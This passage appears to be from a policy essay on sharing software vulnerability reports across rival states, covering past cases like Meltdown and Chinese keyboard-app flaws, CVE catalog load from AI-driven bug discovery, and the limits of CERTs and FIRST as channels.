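Companies have shared vulnerabilities across borders without going through their governments. In January 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Alibaba, about Meltdown and Spectre before it told the US government. These were serious flaws in processor chips, and computer makers and cloud companies needed time to prepare updates. Lenovo used the early notice to work on repairs before the flaws became public. American security experts worried that Beijing had also learned of the flaws early, but nobody has shown that it did, and Alibaba called the suggestion baseless.

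The same sharing would be riskier today, because Lenovo had weeks to work on these flaws and China's 48-hour rule didn't exist yet.

The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had mixed results when it reported security flaws to Chinese vendors. In 2023 it told Tencent that its Sogou keyboard app sent what people typed in a form eavesdroppers could read, and Tencent fixed it. The lab then found similar flaws in keyboard apps from eight companies, seven of them Chinese, and reported those privately as well. By April 1, 2024, most of the companies had fixed their apps, but Honor had not, and Tencent had not fixed another of its keyboards, QQ Pinyin.

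Tencent had received a report from the same researchers the year before and knew how to fix this kind of flaw, so a missing contact can't explain the failure. A better forum or a treaty between CERTs wouldn't necessarily have helped. Some vendors, including American ones, give some products less attention than others.

### What these channels could carry for AI-found flaws

The CVE numbering system can probably handle the volume. Numbering authorities published 15,176 records in the first quarter of 2026, 19 percent more than in the previous quarter. Reserved entries rose by 39 percent, which the CVE Program attributes to AI-driven discovery. AI wasn't the only reason published records grew. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) reports that they ran 46 percent above forecast from January to April. Much of the excess came from GitHub, which was assigning numbers to old warnings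 that had never had any.

At that pace of about 5,000 records a month, Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws would equal seven and a half months of the catalog's output if every one were real and got a number. That load would be heavy, but hundreds of organizations would share it. The program doesn't check each flaw itself. It relies on what authorities attest, as the board acknowledged in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* while discussing poor reports, some of them written with AI. Greater volume could therefore put many errors in the catalog before it overwhelmed the system.

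Vendors will run out of capacity sooner. At a July forum summarized by the CVE Program (2026), CISA's Daniel Larson said that overloaded suppliers may be unable to confirm findings before disclosure deadlines, and that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects that nobody is clearly responsible for. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies finding a flaw themselves and then receiving a report of it from outsiders months later. A Chinese vendor that scans its code with Kimi while Americans scan its firmware with Mythos would also receive duplicate reports.

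Notices issued after a flaw is fixed could become more useful at little risk. In a 2026 trial, Microsoft, Cisco and four other suppliers added notes to CVE records on whether flaws in shared components affected their own products. None of the six is from a rival state. If China's Hikvision could do the same, someone installing a shop's cameras could look up whether a newly published Linux flaw affected a particular model. This would rely on Hikvision to report honestly, but it would not give the company any secret information.

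Private reports before a fix require much more trust from both the sender and the vendor, and a CERT in a country that uses the product could help. Brazil's national CERT, for example, could send Hikvision a finding, press for a deadline and warn Brazilian internet providers if the company missed it. China has less reason to suspect Brazil of saving the flaw for an attack than it has to suspect the United States. (An American company would still need any license that a direct report requires, because it would know where the report was going.)

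A CERT would need far more staff to coordinate vulnerability reports at the scale of AI scanning. Ten coordinators could handle about 2,200 reports a year if each report took one of them a full working day. That is fewer than half of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to open-source projects by early November. CERTs should handle the most severe flaws and the vendors that don't respond to reports, and leave finders to report the rest directly to vendors.

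| Task | Trust it needs | Volume it could handle | Does a channel exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering and notice after a fix | That the vendor describes the flaw accurately | Tens of thousands of flaws a year | Yes, including for Chinese and Russian companies |
| Private reports before a fix | That nobody uses or leaks the flaw while the vendor works | Thousands a year through direct contact; fewer through CERTs | Direct contact works with many vendors; government channels are weak or closed |
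| Shared use of a model | That the user won't search other people's software, and that the host won't keep the findings | A few vendors at a time | No |

None of these bodies is close to hosting a model for both sides to use. FIRST can put teams in touch, but it has never had to control what a member does with a powerful tool. It suspended Huawei over a much smaller exchange of technical information. The CVE program doesn't receive vendors' source code, and its main sponsor is an American security agency. A supervised session would need a new host with its own staff and secure computers, and Washington's permission to keep operating when relations with Beijing worsened.
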